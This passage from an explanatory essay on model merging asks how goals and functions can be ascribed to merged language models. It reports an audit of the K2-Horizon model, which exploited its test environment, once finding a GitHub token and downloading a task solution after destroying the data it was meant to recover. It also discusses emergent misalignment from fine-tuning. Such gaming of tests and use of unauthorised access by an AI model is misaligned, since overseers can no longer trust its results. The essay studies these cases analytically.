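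Training after a merge doesn't always help. Tsymboi and colleagues merged three specialist models, then tried several kinds of further training on the result. General performance stayed about the same, but instruction-following and tool use consistently got slightly worse.

### What later reports disclose

In some reports, merging means averaging checkpoints from a single training run. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints to estimate how well training is going. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports testing similar averages but keeping an unmerged checkpoint as the main base model. The checkpoints in such merges share one history, so there is no conflict between parents to resolve.

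Other developers disclose little. Cohere's public page for Command A+, released in May 2026, mentions supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not merging, and lists "Model dependencies" as "N/A". It is unclear whether Cohere merged specialists again.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is much more open. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from one 375-billion-weight model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. For most weights, including those in the routed experts, the merge averages only the changes from specialists that changed that weight. If only one specialist changed such a weight, the merged model has an exact copy of that specialist's value, which makes it easier to trace where the weight came from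 than in an ordinary average.

| Test | Starting model | Specialist for that skill | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Banking tasks (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (AA-Omniscience) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | No specialist | 46.1 |

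The merged model avoided made-up answers much better than the specialist trained to do so. It also improved at terminal work, which none of the five specialists was trained for. But the comparison includes only the matching specialist's score on each test, and no specialist's score for terminal work. Other specialists may have improved at these tasks too, so the gains may not be behaviour new to the merged model.

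After the merge, the team fine-tuned the model on recorded work by two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Its ancestry therefore includes models that contributed no weights. The team also tracked the model's behaviour in the terminal from stage to stage:

| Behaviour in the terminal | Before the specialists' training | Merged model | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
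| Attempts with five or more turns in a row spent trying to interrupt or quit | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Responses rejected for bad format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

The later fine-tuning explains much of this. The released model had learned to wait when the terminal showed nothing new. Agents in its fine-tuning data waited 70.1% of the time in that situation. In a comparable part of the earlier training data, agents waited in none of 446 such turns.

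An audit of the released model found behaviour that looks more like pursuit of a goal. An AI judge reviewed 500 successful attempts at terminal tasks and flagged 24 for exploiting something in the environment instead of solving the task as intended. In one, the model accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then passed anyway by finding a GitHub access token, locating the task in a public repository and downloading the solution.

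The habit could have come from the specialists' training. The practice environments also contained a GitHub token. Because of an oversight, it initially let models find task solutions in the team's private repositories, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded them for doing so. But the model could also have picked up the habit from the recorded work it imitated after the merge. The audit in *K2-Horizon* covers only the released model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But the team has published checkpoints from every training stage, so other researchers could repeat the audit on earlier ones.

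## Goals judged from present facts, with ancestry as evidence

The audit of K2-Horizon showed that the model sometimes looked up solutions, but it couldn't establish which stage of training led the model to do so. On the present-facts view, evidence of what a model does is the kind that matters, so someone who downloads a merged model with no record of its parents can still find out what its goals are.

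Philosophers have proposed several accounts of this kind but did not develop them for merged models. The verdicts below are therefore extrapolations to the averaged Gemma model, whose parents learned to grade medical prompts and to refuse harmful ones.

| Account | What settles the matter | It refuses a dangerous medical prompt | It fails to grade the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal roles | What parts contribute to an ability that someone wants to explain | Some parts have the function of producing refusals | Not a malfunction, because it mostly lacks the ability |
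| Contribution to goals | What parts regularly contribute to an organism's goals, such as a user's | A function if refusals serve those goals | A malfunction only if similar models normally grade |
| Deployment | What people design, deploy or use the model to do | Correct if they use it to refuse | A malfunction if they use it to grade |
| Best prediction | Which goals best explain its behaviour | Evidence of a goal, such as avoiding harm | Evidence that grading is not its goal |

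### Roles inside the network

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) thought scientists mainly use functions to explain how a larger system can do something. He rejected the idea that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. On an assembly line, a worker's function is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. More exactly, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of the system's ability to do G, if the part can do F and the explanation correctly relies on that fact.

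One of Cummins's examples is the contractile vacuole, a tiny pump that keeps some single-celled organisms from bursting in fresh water. Some marine relatives have the same pump, but their problem is too little water, so the pump can't have the same function there. Cummins thinks its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups.

Similarly, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera's router came from V3-0324, where it learned to choose among V3-0324's experts, but in the Chimera it chooses among R1's. On Cummins's account, choosing among R1's experts is now its function because that helps explain how the Chimera solves problems, so we can identify the router's present function without deciding whether it kept its old one.

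The account could easily assign too many functions. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, so someone could explain the body's "circulatory noise" by what each part adds to it. Cummins replies that such an explanation is hardly worth giving. Assigning functions is useful when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole system's and different in kind, so that most of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. He admits that this is a matter of degree. Assigning functions is of little use for the two-weight network, since two multiplications barely differ from the multiplication they explain, but very useful for a large language model.

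Cummins's account has two larger gaps when applied to a merged model. First, a part can have a function only if it can perform it, so the Gemma average's failure to grade can't count as a malfunction. Second, a whole system has a function only as part of something larger. The model might have a function within a hospital's software, but we can't use the account to determine what the model itself pursues.

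The goal-contribution account described on The Brains Blog is meant to supply a standard. Neurons produce both signals and heat, but only the signals regularly contribute to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The word "regularly" excludes lucky accidents, such as a headache that sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. A part malfunctions if it doesn't contribute at the appropriate rate when the situation calls for it. Digestion that slows during hard exercise isn't malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

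A language model doesn't have these biological goals, so the relevant goals would have to be its users'. If users need the model to refuse requests more than they need it to grade, the averaged Gemma model's poor grading could be an acceptable trade-off, like slow digestion, but if grading matters more to them, it looks like a failure.

But the account still has to explain how something can have a function it never performs. The philosopher Brandon Conley suggests that a part malfunctions when it doesn't play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This works well for hearts, because there are billions to compare. A merged model may be the only one of its kind, and its nearest relatives are its parents, which may behave very differently from each other. Comparing it to its parents would also make its functions depend on its history, which the account was supposed to avoid.

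### What people use the model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes "deployment functions" instead. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. So, contrary to Williams's verdict, the pre-trained model that still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital has made a mistake if people deploy it to answer factual questions.

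Deployment functions don't depend on ancestry, but they can differ between models with the same weights. If one company uses the averaged Gemma model to grade prompts and another uses it to block them, refusing a dangerous prompt is an error at the first company and correct at the second. Dennett (1988) made a similar point in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* with the "two-bitser", a coin detector built to accept US quarters. If its owners move it to Panama to accept a local coin of the same size and weight, a US quarter counts as a fake there, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

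It is less obvious how people's intentions could give functions to the parts of a network. Hurshman argued in 2024 that they can't when the network is opaque, because engineers have no beliefs about what the individual parts do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but the minerals still have the function of forming them, because this helps the concrete survive in the sea, as the Romans wanted. By the same reasoning, a part of a network has a function if it contributes to what people use the whole network for.

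Judging goals from present facts handles one puzzle about merging very well. Choudhary and colleagues found eight attention heads that were necessary in the averaged Gemma model but not in either parent. If people use the model to refuse harmful requests, each of those heads has the function of doing whatever it contributes to refusals, even if it had no such function in either parent.

The reply to Hurshman is less successful for parts that don't work. If a part has a function only when it contributes, a part that contributes nothing has no function and so can't malfunction. The paper says that a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but in a one-off merge, a head that has never worked has no characteristic contribution. The account can still explain occasional failures, because a head that helps with most prompts has a characteristic contribution, which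 it fails to make on the few others.

Basing functions on use creates another problem. If a criminal uses a model to write scam emails, writing them becomes one of its deployment functions, and a refusal is then a malfunction. A defender could say that functions are always relative to a user, so the same refusal can be a malfunction for the criminal and a success for the developer. That seems acceptable for functions but is harder to accept for goals, since the model's own aims presumably don't change when a different customer uses it.

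### A goal nobody wanted

Intended use can't by itself explain a goal that nobody intended. If K2-Horizon's exploits reflect a goal, such as passing the test by any available means, that goal didn't come from its deployment function, because its developers wanted it to solve the tasks properly. Cummins noted in 1975 that the real and intended functions of complex computers are likely to differ.

The best reply is that deployment functions were never meant to explain goals. A guard dog's function is to protect a house, but its goal at a given moment may be to get the meat a burglar is holding. The dog eats the meat because it is hungry, and this counts as a failure because the owner keeps the dog to protect the house. Similarly, how a merged model is used could determine what it is supposed to do, while other present facts determine what it is trying to do. This distinction is sensible, but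 it means that we can't use deployment functions to work out whose goals a merged model has.

### The goal that best predicts behaviour

Interpretationism is a more direct account of goals. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply it to text that refers to something new. They first defend the idea that a language model is like a printing press, whose products get their meaning from what people wrote. This idea is harder to defend when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because the name has no human original to inherit its meaning from. The difficulty disappears if the model has intentions of its own.

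New behaviour in a merged model presents the same problem, with parent models in place of human writers. The averaged model discussed earlier starts saving backup copies of files before risky steps, although neither parent did. Butlin's account probably wouldn't count this as an action, but an interpretationist would look at what else the model does. If it finds another place for the copies when the usual folder is full, and stops making them when someone else has already made some, a goal of protecting the files explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures can have such attitudes, which don't require consciousness or intelligence.

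Purpose could also be tied to optimisation without requiring a history of it. On this proposal, something has a purpose if we can predict a lot about it by supposing that some process optimised it for that purpose, whether or not any process did. Swampman is a chance double of a person. His heart counts as being for pumping, because anyone who supposes that it was optimised to pump will correctly predict its valves and chambers.

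The problem with this proposal is that accidents can have purposes. If drifting particles happened to spell out a correct sum, that sum would seem to mean something. Merging models can produce such cases without an extraordinary coincidence. When the parents (2, 0) and (0, 2) have both learned to output 0, their average copies its input as if someone had optimised it for copying, even though all the optimisation in its past was for something else. A defender could reply that two numbers give us very little to predict, so a hypothesis about the model's goal explains almost nothing here. In a large model that solved thousands of problems, the same kind of hypothesis would explain a great deal, and it would be odd to dismiss the result as an accident.

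### When several goals fit

Several goals can fit the same behaviour, which is the usual objection to inferring goals from behaviour. Suppose a developer merges two travel agents, one trained to book cheap trains and the other to book fast ones. On routes where the cheapest train is also the fastest, an observer can't tell from the merged model's bookings whether it prefers low fares or speed.

More tests can distinguish between many of these possibilities. Suppose the merged model accepts a journey 30 minutes longer to save £10, but not to save £5. If it has one weighted goal, it values an hour at somewhere between £10 and £20. Testing it on further choices can narrow this range and show whether the same value predicts what it does on new routes. We could not have worked out this figure from either parent's training, because one parent learned only about price and the other only about time.

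The tests might instead show that no single value fits the model's choices. The model might choose the cheap train when the prompt lists prices first and the fast one when it lists times first. Or it might prefer train A to B, B to C, and C to A. An interpretationist should then say that the model has no settled goal about how to trade price against time. This conclusion resembles the partial-indeterminacy answer, but here the indeterminacy comes from the model's inconsistent choices rather than from a conflict between its parents' histories. A merged model whose parents conflicted could still choose consistently.

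Any finite set of tests will probably leave some ambiguity about a model's goals. A model that always books trains within budget may care about the budget, or about the approval it expects for staying within it. Historical theorists can't use this as a decisive objection, because training data can also fit more than one description, as the examples of bad medical advice did.

### History as evidence

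Someone can accept a present-facts account and still use a model's history as evidence. Elber-Dorozko makes this distinction for brains in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. A system's history need not define what it computes, since two systems with different pasts can work the same way, but it is useful evidence for researchers trying to find out how the system works.

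Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time and notices that it gives off heat. The scientist builds a radiator as a model of the bulb. The radiator also warms up when connected to electricity and produces just as much heat, but it is a poor model. If the scientist knew that someone had designed the bulb to give light, the thin wire inside the glass would make more sense.

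Elber-Dorozko responds to the objection that a system's history may not match its present workings, as in the Swampman case, by arguing that such mismatches are too rare to matter in practice. Swamp-people never appear, and first mutations tend to be small changes to something that already worked. Merging weakens this reply, because a merge can change billions of weights at once and people merge models every day. The parents' training is still informative, but a merged model can differ from what that training would suggest much more than a newborn animal can differ from its ancestors.

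Even without merging, training data can be an unreliable guide to how a model will behave. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on the same insecure computer code. With LoRA adapters, 3.41% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.34% under full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The difference also appeared in the base model, at 1.84% and 0.06%, so it didn't depend on earlier training to be helpful and safe. Bad medical advice, by contrast, produced broad misalignment even under full fine-tuning. Someone who knew only that a parent model had been trained on insecure code could misjudge its rate of misaligned answers by a factor of ten. A useful record of a model's ancestry includes the training method as well as the data and, for a merged model, the merging method.

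### Choosing which questions to ask

Ancestry is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a developer wants to merge a harmful medical adapter, which misbehaves on 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, with a benign adapter given a mixing weight of 0.4. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, a merge with these proportions kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm. The developer should therefore expect the merged model to misbehave on 4% of general questions (40% × 10%) and about 22% of medical ones (60% × 37%).

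If the merged model misbehaves on a share r of prompts, the chance that it misbehaves on none of n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, for twenty general prompts and 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%, for twenty medical prompts. To reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%, the developer would need 74 general prompts but only about 12 medical ones.

Without a record of the parents, the developer might not think to test medical questions in particular. Suppose they spread twenty prompts evenly over ten fields, including medicine, and the model misbehaves at the general rate in the other nine. The chance of missing the problem is then 0.78² × 0.96¹⁸, or about 29%. That is lower than if they asked only general questions but far higher than if they asked only medical ones.

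The right test also depends on the other parent and the merging method. In the table, the harmful parent has the same assumed rates, and the other parent, if misaligned, is also assumed to misbehave on 40% of general questions.

| Partner and method | Questions | Share retained | Expected misbehaviour | Chance that 20 prompts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, weighted average | General | 10% | 4% | 44% |
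| Benign, weighted average | Medical | 37% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Benign, TIES | General | 1% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Benign, TIES | Medical | 9% | 5.4% | 33% |
| Misaligned, weighted average | General | 96% | 38% | Under 0.01% |

Twenty general questions would almost certainly reveal the problem with a misaligned partner, but with a benign partner and TIES, even twenty medical questions would miss it a third of the time. The TIES figures come from a smaller comparison of merging methods, in which a weighted average kept 5% of the broad misalignment and 28% of the narrow harm instead of 10% and 37%. The expected rates are therefore too rough to replace a test's result, but they are good enough for choosing which test to run.

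How much a clean result should change the developer's mind depends on the test. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that the merged model misbehaves at the expected rates and that the merge removed the harm completely. Twenty clean answers to general questions lower the probability that the model still misbehaves only from 50% to about 31%, while twenty clean answers to medical questions lower it to about 0.7%. Evidence from ancestry should work this way, with the model's behavior able to overturn expectations based on its parents. If the parents' training by itself determined that the model had the goal of giving bad advice, no number of clean answers could show that the goal had gone.

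These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and cover the same range of questions as those used to measure the rates. Zhou and Rodolà used only eight general questions, which they asked many times. An average rate of 4% could mean that the model misbehaves 32% of the time on one question and never on the other seven. A tester who left out that one question would find no misbehavior, however many times they asked the others.

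### Looking inside the merged model

Internal analysis may give some idea of how a model would behave on prompts nobody has tried. For example, a tester could measure how far each prompt shifts the merged model's internal activity in the direction that researchers have linked to broad misalignment. If the shift were a reliable sign, it could reveal a weakened tendency even when all twenty answers looked harmless. The tester could then remove the shift and see whether any remaining bad answers disappeared.

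The same approach could help explain why the averaged Gemma model grades so badly. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the correct grade from the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeded, that would suggest the information had survived the merge, though researchers would still have to show that the model used it.

The philosopher Zerilli argues that to judge whether an automated decision is justified, it is often enough to explain it in terms of aims and reasons that track the system's behaviour, although some cases require a deeper explanation. A merged model that passes every test but has a parent trained to cause harm seems to need one. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether a language model has a mind, so good predictions alone wouldn't satisfy them either.

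But internal analysis can find things that aren't there. Elber-Dorozko describes a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that could start three video games. They seemed to find a "Donkey Kong transistor", needed only for that game, although chips don't have transistors for particular games. In 2018 Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that never calculated how valuable each action was, but standard analyses detected those values in its activity.

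In both cases, researchers could recognise the mistake because they already knew the system's design. Elber-Dorozko therefore challenges people who think history is irrelevant to say how else scientists should choose among the many computations that fit their data. There is a partial answer for merged models, because researchers can read every weight, change any part and rerun the model as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. They can also compare a merged model with its parents, if they know which models those are.

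### Why testing the parents isn't enough

Zhou and Rodolà warn developers who have tested both parents not to skip testing the merged model. They conclude that an audit of one parent describes the merged model only when the other parents share the audited behaviour, which nobody can assume when different people trained the parents.

Even that condition isn't strong enough in general. In the two-weight network, both parents can pass a test for outputting 0 while their average fails it. Merging may seldom change large models so completely, but tests of either parent alone can't measure the cross term between their task vectors. Parents can also make a merge look worse than it is. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's merges, a 10% share of a retrieval adapter removed both kinds of harm, so a developer who rejected the merge because of its harmful parent would have rejected a model with neither.

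Test results for one merge don't necessarily apply to another merge of the same parents, either. In the Chimera experiments, R1's closing tag appeared so suddenly that a test at a share of 0.50 would have wrongly predicted how a model at 0.51 behaves.
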